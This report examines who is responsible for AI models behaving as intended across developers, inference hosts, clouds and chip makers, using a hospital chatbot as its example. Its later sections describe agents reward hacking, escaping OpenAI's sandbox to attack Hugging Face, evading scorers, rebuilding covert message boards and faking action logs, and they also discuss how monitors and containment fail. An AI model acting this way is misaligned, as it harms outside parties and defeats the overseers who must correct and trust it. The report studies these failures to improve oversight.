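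Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts of Kimi K2 were only 61–72% similar to Moonshot's own version in how the model called tools, such as a search or a database. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives November 2025 results for a later model, K2 Thinking. On the same set of requests, the model called a tool 1,958 times on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 times on its faster one, and 1,703 times on Fireworks. All the calls on Fireworks had the correct format, but there were 13% fewer of them than on the standard service. If the hospital's chatbot were an agent, a gap like this could mean that it checked a patient's allergy list less often before answering.

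The fault sometimes lies with the model's developer rather than the host. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with the vLLM serving program. It recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. These templates come with the model, so at least part of the problem was in the developer's own files, and a host that followed Moonshot's original release exactly would still have had that part.

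Moonshot now publishes most of its tests, gives hosts early access to new models and works with the makers of serving software to fix the causes of differences between hosts. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which a commercial host can easily afford. Moonshot's own hosted service competes with the companies it grades, so they have reason to check its results, and they can rerun every test except one programming test.

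Some differences are easier to find because hosts document them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found 23 companies offering the same DeepSeek model in late 2025. Hosts varied in speed, in how they reported errors and in the longest text they accepted. A host with a low limit might reject a long patient record or cut off part of it. Li and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers. They also work for a company that directs customers' requests to different hosts, which gains if customers think hosts differ.

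### Faulty chips during training

Compression and wrong settings affect one host's copy of a model, but silent data corruption during training can affect the weights that every host receives. A chip may pass its factory tests and then make errors only under certain conditions or after years of heavy use.

Developers monitor a training run mainly by watching the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can look normal while the weights drift away from those of a run without hardware errors. This is worrying because developers could miss the drift, though the different weights are not necessarily worse.

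Other errors are easier to see. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that faults could cause sudden jumps in the loss, invalid numbers that spread through the calculation, or lasting damage to the weights. Their check flags suspicious updates, and the developer then repeats the latest training step. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

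The harm an error does also depends on where it occurs. Xia, Xu and colleagues' *TrainSDC* (2026) found that errors made while the model was calculating its predictions did the most lasting harm in the part that decides which earlier words are relevant to the current one. The harm from errors made while the program was working out how to change the weights depended more on the size of the numbers involved. Protecting the vulnerable steps slowed training by only 1.65% to 6.76%. *TrainSDC* deliberately injected the errors into models with about a billion weights or fewer, so the slowdown for the largest models, which train on thousands of chips, is unknown.

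The chip maker knows which defects its factory tests can miss, the cloud platform knows which machines have failed before, and the developer can see the suspicious update. If the developer repeats the training step without reporting the chip, the platform may assign the same chip to its next customer.

### Who could have acted

The companies that could find, repair and disclose a problem are often different ones.

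| Cause | Who could have detected it | Who could have fixed it | Who told users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Anyone who repeated a prompt | The host, for one type of chip | Mainly researchers |
| Anthropic's compiler error | Anthropic, with more sensitive tests; Google, by testing its compiler | Anthropic, by avoiding the faulty method; Google, by correcting it | Anthropic |
| Compression | The host, which chose it; outsiders, with statistical tests | The host | One of nine hosts in 2024, Together AI; otherwise researchers |
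| Wrong settings | The host or Moonshot, by comparing results | The host; Moonshot, for the chat template | Moonshot |
| Silent data corruption in training | The developer, from strange updates; the platform and chip maker, by testing chips | The developer, by repeating the step; the platform, by removing the chip | The developer, if anyone |

It makes the most sense to hold the inference host accountable for running a model faithfully, because it chooses the precision, settings and software and is the only party that can compare them all with what the developer specified. When the developer runs its own model, as in the hospital example, it has this responsibility too. When a cloud platform runs an open model, the developer may have no contract with the platform and can do little beyond publishing good instructions and tests.

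The developer should still answer for the instructions, and the chip maker for its compiler. But this helps the hospital only if its contract defines "the same model". The contract could specify the weights version, the precision, the main settings and the longest text the host accepts, and require notice before any of them change. It can't realistically guarantee identical wording in every answer, because of rounding.

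### How to check a host

A customer with a copy of the weights can make a fairly strict check. Karvonen and colleagues do this using the seed, the starting number that determines each "random" choice of token.

1. The host answers a prompt using a seed that the checker knows.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than writing the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
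3. At each position, the checker calculates *z* = *s* + *T* · *g* for every possible token, where *s* is the model's score, *T* is the temperature and *g* is the random number that the seed produces.
4. The token with the highest *z* is the one the host should have chosen. The checker records how far the host's actual token falls below it, which is zero if they match.
5. The checker averages these gaps and compares the result with the gaps from machines known to be honest.

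More than 98% of tokens normally match. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished models compressed to 4 bits from uncompressed ones. It is less sensitive when the host and the checker use different GPUs, because the checker has to allow for more rounding differences. In one model, the normal differences between two types of Nvidia GPU made a small change in temperature hard to detect. A customer whose host doesn't share its seeds can set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from token selection.

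The hospital can't do this with a closed model because it has no copy of the weights. It can regularly run a fixed set of its own questions, or have its software supplier do so. If a host reveals token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues' single-letter test would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, revealed these probabilities. The test also compares a host only with its own past results, so it would miss a model that the host had compressed from the start.

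Statistical checks also make errors. Zhang and colleagues tested Gao's method on honest and dishonest endpoints they had set up. It missed 19% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints about 5% of the time. Compression is harder to catch than a different model, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detecting it depended on the model and the choice of test prompts. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), which is about compressed model files that don't work, cites research finding that checks based only on a model's answers don't reliably detect compression or partial substitution.

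In partial substitution, a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because honest hosts already differ in their settings, and a fair test has to tolerate those differences. Rival tests adjusted to allow for them could not detect a host that swapped the model for 10% of 200 requests. *API-TAIL* instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature, since a change in settings tends to shift all the answers together.

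A dishonest host might also recognise test questions and answer those with the full model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses natural-looking prompts to try to prevent this. Ordinary exam scores can mislead too. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled a small Qwen model, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately. The Qwen model scored 43% on hard science questions, against 45% for the real GPT-4o-mini, so a customer who tested only science would probably not have noticed the difference. On competition mathematics, it scored 3% against 14%.

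Cryptography could provide stronger evidence, because a host can produce a mathematical proof that it ran a particular calculation. But a full proof is far too slow for a chatbot. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) verifies only a small, selected share of requests, which reduced the host's output by less than 1%. This would catch a host that cheats regularly for profit, but probably not one that made a single serious error. Attestation would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler error either, because faulty software can have a valid fingerprint.

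### Do safety tests carry over?

A developer's safety results reflect how it ran the model during testing. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured whether a model's refusals change when the host processes requests in larger batches. The experiment gave three small models harmful requests and, for comparison, ordinary knowledge questions, first one at a time and then in batches of up to 32. The models always chose the top-scoring token.

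An automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the ordinary ones. But Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. Rounding seems to have been the cause, because 22 of 55 suspect cases changed again with standard vLLM and none did with batch-invariant software.

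A wider test of 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%. More of the changes went from answering to refusing (159) than from refusing to answering (81), so larger batches did not generally make the models more dangerous. Models whose wording changed most often also tended to have the most changes in refusals, so developers can easily screen for fragile models by measuring how often their wording changes. The type of safety training made no detectable difference.

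These rates are low, and batching is probably not a hospital's biggest concern. Still, a service that handles a million harmful requests could respond differently to more than a thousand of them. Most of the models were small, a single person reviewed the disputed answers, and the experiments did not compare commercial hosts. Kadadekar reports that compression had much larger effects than batching in related studies, and recommends testing compression first.

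Zhang and colleagues compared safety across services, using a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful the answers were. Under one attack, the score for GPT-5-mini rose from 0.02 on the official service to 0.04 on one reseller. Under another, the score for Gemini-2.5-flash fell from 0.90 to about 0.67. Some resellers may have substituted other models, so these figures can't show how much the same weights would vary between honest hosts. Either way, a safety score obtained through an unverified reseller may be too high or too low for the model it names.

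Test results may not carry over even between one company's own services. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared models accessed through companies' chatbots with models accessed through the same companies' programming interfaces, which software suppliers use. On a test of social bias, scores hardly varied between accounts, so the gap between chatbot and programming interface scores was probably not due to companies sending different customers to different machines. The hospital should be wary of safety results for a developer's public chatbot if its own software accesses the model another way.

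The developer usually has the best safety tests, but when an outside host runs the model, those tests need to be run on the host's system. Moonshot's arrangement for tool calls could work for refusals too, with the developer supplying the tests and each host running them at its normal batch size and precision. After its three faults, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. A hospital could reasonably ask its supplier when the last safety test was run, on which host, and what has changed since.

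## Who makes sure a model does what it is meant to do?

A model can run exactly as its developer tested it and still do something nobody wanted. Suppose the hospital turns its chatbot into an agent that orders blood tests and books scans. The model developer can train the model not to change a patient's record without permission. The cloud platform can filter the model's inputs and outputs, and the software company and the hospital can decide which systems the agent may use. Since September 2026, Nvidia has also offered tools that enforce such limits from outside the model.

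Training shapes what a model tries to do, while most of the other measures only limit what it can get done.

| Party | What it can do about behaviour | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train and test the model, write standing instructions, withhold it from release | Control how every customer connects the model to tools |
| Cloud platform | Filter prompts and answers, set rules of use, supply closed-off environments for agents | Change what another company's model learned in training |
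| Deployer, with its software supplier | Choose the agent's records, tools and accounts, and require a person's approval | Retrain a closed model |
| Chip maker | Supply software and hardware that enforce limits others have chosen | Judge whether a permitted action is a good one |

As a last resort, a developer can withhold a model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public because of concerns about the model's behaviour, according to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*.

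### Why training is not enough

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer wants good work, and scores usually rise with its quality. But an attempt that cheats can score high even when the work is poor, and training then makes cheating more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking.

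In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI gives examples from its own training runs. One agent was asked to rebuild a software library by trying inputs and observing the outputs. It instead broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test website that gave it no way to set the time. It took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time. Both agents earned a reward for what they did.

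This kind of probing became more common during one training run that OpenAI examined. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but the work is hard to finish, partly because customers sometimes want an agent to take shortcuts. A hospital, for example, would want an agent to find a quicker way to book a scan, but not to find a colleague's password.

Testing catches some of these problems, but the results depend on the test conditions. OpenAI's agents were more likely to break the rules when their tasks were harder and when they had longer to reason. A developer that tests an agent only on short, solvable tasks could miss what the same agent does after failing at a task for hours.

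### Filters and permissions

Many platforms and software suppliers put filters around a model. Nvidia's earlier tool for this is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that applies fixed rules to a language model's inputs and outputs. It can detect attempts to talk a model out of its rules, check facts and block harmful content, using filters from Nvidia and other companies, according to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's account of how it manages the risks of its own models.

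The hospital's software supplier could use NeMo Guardrails to catch a summary that contradicts the patient's record. But a text filter may miss the harm in an action. A command to cancel an appointment looks harmless unless the filter has information showing that the patient needs the appointment.

Permissions control an agent's actions more directly. If a hospital gives its agent read-only access to patient records, the agent should be unable to alter them, regardless of how the developer trained it. Platforms increasingly sell these controls as a service. In Red Hat's version, called "Bring Your Own Agent", the customer supplies the agent and Red Hat supplies the security policies, gateways and sandboxes (closed-off environments in which agents run).

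An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. NVIDIA argues that the harness is a poor place for a security guarantee because users can modify it, so it can't reliably protect its own rules. This is a good argument for enforcing permissions in a separate program that the agent can't reach.

Even if access rules were perfectly enforced, a hospital agent with permission to order blood tests could still order the wrong ones. Access rules can't be used to judge whether a patient needs a scan, so choosing the right tests still depends on the developer's training and on the doctors who check the orders.

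### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in a sandbox meant to keep its agents apart from one another and off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

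METR, which evaluates AI models, found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR believes OpenAI had never built such a check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

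Several organisations owned the boundaries that failed.

| Boundary | Who owned it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI | It rewarded agents for going beyond their tasks |
| Test tasks | Their creators, and OpenAI, which chose to use them | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests |
| Separation between agents | OpenAI | Agents shared a service for installing software and left one another messages there |
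| The software-installation service | JFrog, which wrote it, and OpenAI, which ran its own copy | Unknown flaws gave agents a route to the internet |
| Response to alerts | OpenAI | Staff traced suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and let them continue |
| Account credentials | Users of Hugging Face and other services | They had left credentials exposed in public |
| Production servers | Hugging Face | Flaws let agents run their own commands |

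OpenAI owned most of these boundaries, including those that could have stopped the attack before it reached anyone else. JFrog had to repair the flaws in its code, but METR says the service was not explicitly designed to keep users from communicating, so OpenAI could not rely on it for that. Hugging Face's flaws would have exposed it to any skilled intruder. Still, neither Hugging Face nor its users had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

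The unsolved tasks caused a lot of harm. They made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The task set's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have removed the doubtful ones or given agents a way to report broken tasks.

OpenAI missed several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also points out. Agents began leaving one another notes in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. But in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand how significant these findings were. This failure happened inside one company, whereas frameworks for dividing responsibility concentrate on the boundaries between companies.

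The events of early July are also the best evidence that outside limits don't change what a model tries to do. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the software-installation service. It shut the service down, removed the shared password from new work and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents regained internet access and built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks the earlier message board was open, and training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

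One boundary that did hold, according to Modal, was the isolation of its cloud platform. An agent took over an application that a customer had put on Modal without requiring a login, and used it as a base for the attack. The customer's mistake exposed only the customer's own application, which is how a shared-responsibility model should work.

### What OpenAI's product safeguards might have caught

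OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack. Its filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. In preliminary experiments, using the standing instructions and harness from its products also reduced the models' tendency to break into outside systems by as much as a factor of 100.

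These results are encouraging for a hospital that uses the finished product and suggest that instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably without retraining. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after the event, and METR could not check the claim because its investigation did not cover how well safeguards work. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any important removals.

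The filters would not have been practical for these tests, because they would have flagged the hacking tasks OpenAI set as well as the attack it did not ask for. A developer that needs to measure dangerous abilities has to turn such filters off and rely on the sandbox to contain the model.

### Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform

Nvidia launched its platform on 28 September 2026, citing recent cases of agents escaping from test environments. NVIDIA (2026) compares the problem to the early web, which became safer when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page. Nvidia wants to isolate agents in the same way.

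Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes three layers. The application layer contains the model, its tools and its data. The runtime layer runs the agent and enforces the rules on what it may access. The infrastructure layer supplies the hardware and network connections.

OpenShell, the free, open-source part of the platform, works at the runtime layer. The hospital or its supplier writes a policy that lists the files, networks, tools and credentials the agent may use, and OpenShell denies everything else by default, according to NVIDIA. A program uses formal logic to check what a policy actually permits. The agent can reach the network only through a supervisor program outside its sandbox. A policy can let the agent read from a service but not write to it, and the agent can use the service without seeing the password.

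Sentry, the optional hardware part, monitors agents from BlueField-4, a separate chip that handles a server's network traffic. In one of Nvidia's server designs, this chip sits on the only path between the agent and its model, so Sentry can cut the agent off from the model that plans its next step. Nvidia says it can do so within milliseconds. An agent that took over the server's main processor would still not control Sentry. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that Nvidia has given few details of how this works.

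The launch post's AI-generated summary lists five principles, including a "shared responsibility model across labs, enterprises, and hardware providers". Another principle is to give agents more authority as their reasoning becomes more visible. Hardware providers cannot do this without the labs' help. An earlier NVIDIA post distinguishes between an agent's behaviour, the definition of its policy and the enforcement of that policy. These correspond roughly to the lab, the enterprise and the hardware provider.

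This division is sensible, but it puts a heavy burden on the hospital. If the hospital writes a policy that gives the agent access to every patient's record, OpenShell will enforce that policy. Nvidia could say that its software worked, and the developer could say that its model only used the access it had. The hospital would need help from its software supplier to write a narrower policy, and its contract should specify who checks it.

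### Partners and tests

More than 100 organisations are working with the platform's technologies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Palantir, SpaceXAI and Hugging Face. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and OpenAI were not on the list at launch. HotHardware attributes their absence to competition over AI chips, but this is a guess, and it fits AMD better than OpenAI.

The number of partners is a poor guide to how many are using the platform. Scale AI's chief executive said at the launch that his company was using the reference design, but Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes Scale AI as still working towards an integration.

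OpenAI's customers can use OpenShell despite OpenAI's absence. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* notes that OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent, runs inside OpenShell without changes. But the July attack began in OpenAI's own research environment, where only OpenAI can decide which controls to use.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the whole platform. Nvidia ran its own experiment, with ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours, in which agents tried to gain permission to change a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about the agents' requests and wrongly approved one, but OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. No agent changed the repository.

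The experiment shows why a second check is useful, since the AI reviewer alone would have let one request through. But twelve sessions are too few to show that breaches are rare. Even if each session had a 22% chance of a breach, Nvidia would have had about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The experiment also lasted nine hours in total and had one target, whereas OpenAI's agents worked together for days and could choose their own targets.

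### Could it have stopped the breach?

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" if AI labs had used it early on to test their models, ITPro reports. Whether it could have done so differs for each boundary that failed.

OpenShell would probably have helped with the shared password, because it would have let OpenAI's agents install software without having the password. The agents used the password to build their first message board and, in June, to gain higher privileges.

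The message board is a harder case. METR found that agents could leave messages using only the minimal permissions they needed to install software. A policy that allowed the installation would probably have allowed the messages too, unless whoever wrote it had foreseen this use. When Nvidia introduced OpenShell, Trend Micro argued that trust between agents is the "wrong problem" for this kind of tool. Trend Micro's AI security business works with Nvidia on OpenShell, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the company had little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

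The agents reached the internet through flaws in a service they had permission to use. Restricting only the agents might therefore have failed, because the service itself could connect to the internet. OpenAI would have had to restrict the service as well.

The argument for Sentry is stronger. Some agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and a monitor on a separate chip should survive that. Agents also worked on faking the records of their own actions. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All of these were small trials, and OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use. A record that agents cannot reach would still be valuable if they got better at faking records.

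A monitor has to recognise an attack, and somebody has to act on the warning. OpenAI's staff had a warning on 27 June and decided not to stop the tests. Sentry could cut agents off automatically, but in a test of hacking skills it would have to identify which hacking OpenAI had asked for.

Boitano's claim is therefore plausible but unproven. The platform could have stopped the breach if OpenAI had written strict policies, confined the shared service and let Sentry act without approval. OpenAI could also have done much of this without Nvidia. OpenAI's plan to prevent another attack includes virtual machines for risky work, two independent layers of network isolation, and monitors that read agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

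### Nvidia's commercial interest

The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team* links Nvidia's recruitment of safety engineers to its chip business: Nvidia gains if companies trust agents, because agents need chips. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face also gives it its own reasons to want better protection from other companies' agents.

The commercial objection applies more to Sentry than to OpenShell. OpenShell runs on processors from other companies, and anyone can inspect its code. Sentry runs only on Nvidia's own servers, so a model developer that rents Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips cannot currently use it. Futurum Group adds that if OpenShell became the standard, Nvidia would control the boundary around agents built on its competitors' models. Cloud platforms have their own controls for agents and may not want to give Nvidia that power.

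The platform may still be effective. A chip maker is well placed to build a monitor on separate hardware, and nobody else in the hospital's supply chain could easily do it. But the hospital should want evidence from someone who doesn't sell the hardware.

Mother Jones objects that Nvidia's proposals are in effect an alternative to regulation, given Huang's view that AI safety is an engineering problem. The platform is voluntary, so a developer in a hurry can leave it out, just as OpenAI did not act on warnings in June. The objection concerns how Nvidia and its allies use the platform in political arguments, not whether it works. A government could require developers to contain their agents but let them choose the tools.

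### Nvidia's duties for its own models

Nvidia also has to make sure that its own models behave as intended. In the process that Simkin and colleagues describe, each model is rated from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its abilities and its autonomy, and the highest rating sets the model's level. An agent that works under human oversight is level 4, which requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. An agent that acts without a user's approval is level 5, and a committee such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee has to approve it. Simkin and colleagues call this committee independent, but it is part of Nvidia.

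The detailed assessment scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability)

Frequency can score up to 4 and each of the other factors up to 2, so the highest possible score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In one example, a model that could spread disinformation starts at 49. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model and adding a hidden watermark reduce the score to 5.

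How far Nvidia can reduce a model's risk depends on who runs the model. Nvidia can limit how fast people use a model on its own service, but not how fast they use a downloaded copy. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk of a downloadable model, and Nvidia publishes many of its models for download.

Nvidia stated in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, which it defined as models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. A model that only matched its competitors' best would therefore not count. However, an agent's autonomy can put it at level 4 or 5 even if it is not a frontier model by this definition. Nemotron 4 Super, Nvidia's forthcoming model for agents, would probably reach at least level 4.

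But Nvidia has to assess a downloadable model's level of autonomy before it knows how people will use the model. A hospital could run Nemotron on its own appliance with a doctor approving every order and later switch the approvals off to save time. The agent would then fit Nvidia's description of level 5, but no committee at Nvidia would have assessed the hospital's use.

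## Should chip makers and clouds refuse customers who build unsafe AI?

Nvidia can choose who gets its chips, though it cannot supervise everyone who downloads its models. A cloud platform can close a customer's account. If a developer kept running dangerous experiments after a serious accident, some people would want its suppliers to stop serving it. Others think a company that sells computing power should not judge its customers' models.

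The case for supplier responsibility rests on four premises:

1. Only a few companies supply the computing power that advanced AI needs.
2. They can see the largest uses of it, or stop them.
3. They profit from those uses.
4. The duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.

Critics reply that accelerators are general-purpose products and that a supplier can't judge a model from outside. They add that closer inspection would threaten customers' privacy, and that refusals would give dominant companies power over their rivals.

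The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. Recording who rents 10,000 accelerators is a much smaller job than deciding whether the model trained on them is safe, and the four premises support a duty to keep records better than a duty to judge safety.

### Would a refusal stop anyone?

The supply of advanced accelerators is concentrated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in manufacturing equipment. It reports that leading developers typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s to train a model. Nvidia also orders scarce components far in advance. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast cited an estimate of $250 billion in such commitments, Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed that other companies would find this hard to match. A developer that lost its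 supplier could not replace 100,000 accelerators quickly.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a refusal by one of them would slow Anthropic down but not stop it. Several suppliers would probably have to refuse together to stop a large developer, and competitors who agree to boycott a customer risk an antitrust case. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports that AI developers who agreed to slow down together already face an antitrust lawsuit.

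A chip maker also loses much of its power once it has delivered the chips. Nvidia can refuse the next order, but the accelerators already in a data centre keep working. A cloud platform, by contrast, can cut off an existing customer the same day. But once a developer has finished training and copied the weights elsewhere, it can run a few copies of the model on far fewer accelerators than it needed for training. The first premise is therefore strongest for cloud platforms and for training runs that have not yet started.

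### What a supplier can see

Large training runs are hard to hide from the company that owns the machines. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so the time needed with *N* chips is about

time = 10^26 / (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds

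This computation would take about a month on 100,000 chips and more than ten years on 750. A cloud platform will notice a customer that uses 100,000 chips for a month, because it has to bill for that use.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that platforms can learn more than this without reading a customer's data, because they largely already hold the information needed to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computing a job has used. Scher and Thiergart, however, think that classifying work from outside signs such as power consumption is likely to be difficult. The two views are compatible, because Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state is trying to hide the work. An ordinary company has less reason to disguise a training run, but it could still spread the run across several clouds, and then no single platform would see its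 full size.

The amount of computing power a customer uses is also a poor guide to safety. A developer could use more of it on a harmless medical model than a competitor uses on a dangerous hacking agent. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the important warning signs were inside OpenAI: impossible test tasks, disabled safeguards and agents leaving one another messages. A supplier that measured only chip use would probably have seen nothing unusual.

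A cloud platform could find such problems itself only by reading its tenants' code, prompts and logs, which confidential computing is designed to prevent. The critics' worry about privacy is justified, because a platform that searched the hospital's chatbot for signs of unsafe AI would also see the patients' records.

But suppliers can also learn about a developer by reading published incident reports, asking for the results of an outside audit or waiting for a regulator's finding. After METR published its investigation in August, no OpenAI supplier could say it didn't know about the attack.

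### Profit and the cheapest precaution

Profit alone doesn't create a duty to supervise, since the electricity company profits from the same data centre and has no such duty. But suppliers who profit can reasonably be asked to pay for some precautions, and they have a motive to overlook problems. 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese account of an interview with Huang, reports him saying that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to build and can be rented out for $40–50 billion a year. Huang sells the chips for these data centres, so his figures may be optimistic, but even a fraction of that rent would be a strong reason to keep a customer.

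Which company can most easily prevent harm depends on the harm. If a smuggler rents accelerators through a shell company, the cloud platform can check who owns that company more easily than anyone else in the chain. If a training program rewards cheating, the developer can see the reward and change it. A chip maker or cloud platform would have to hire its own researchers and repeat much of the developer's work to find the same fault.

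Experts seem to agree that developers should do most of this work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. They rated how responsible each of seven types of actor was for each risk, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

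| Actor | Responsibility for addressing AI risks |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Median of 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Median of 4–5 for most risks |
| People who use AI | At most moderate |
| People affected by AI | Median of 2–3 for most risks |
| Infrastructure providers | "Comparatively low" |

One participant argued that "upstream" actors were far more responsible than those downstream. But the panel gave infrastructure providers a low rating, even though chip makers and clouds are further upstream than developers. This suggests that the panel cared more about who makes the design choices. Saeri and colleagues compare this with product liability, which they say falls on those closest to the choices that shape the outcome.

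The study doesn't establish what suppliers are obliged to do, because its definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to act with its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. A low rating could therefore mean that infrastructure providers should do little, or only that they can do little at present. The infrastructure category also grouped clouds and other sellers of computing power with data suppliers, although the two groups have quite different powers.

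The experts also rated infrastructure providers as the least vulnerable actors, with a median of 2 for most risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that developers may take too few precautions because other people suffer much of the harm. Suppliers may do the same if the harm reaches them even less often, which is a reason to give them at least some legal duties.

### Jensen Huang's position

Huang gave his fullest answer in an interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, published on 23 September 2026. According to Clubic, he said developers should be responsible for their models from design to sale, and compared them to car makers, who should not sell a robotaxi before making sure it can drive safely. Klein pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet on sale. Huang replied that a lab whose experiment goes wrong has to find the cause and change how it tests.

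He then said that if a lab admits it has no way to contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage would be too great. Tom's Hardware quotes him as adding that the company could face civil and criminal liability. He did not say that Nvidia would shut the labs down.

Huang would rely mainly on existing law. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that he opposed relief from antitrust or product-liability law for AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could work together on safety. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang also supported outside auditors. He was open to new rules for particular products such as robotaxis.

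Klein objected that legal liability had not stopped banks from taking the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis. This is a good objection because a developer collects the rewards of moving quickly straight away, whereas a court may take years to award damages, which may exceed what the company can pay. Huang's estimate of AI labs' spending also gives some reason to doubt that liability is working. By 董's account, Huang said Nvidia puts 80% of its research and development into checking its products, while AI labs put about 80% into making models more capable and 20% into evaluating their safety. He thought the labs should gradually reverse this ratio.

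In October, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he answered, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He said Nvidia would talk to the company first. He added that Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies, that its technology is general-purpose, and that there is a limit to how far it judges customers' use of it.

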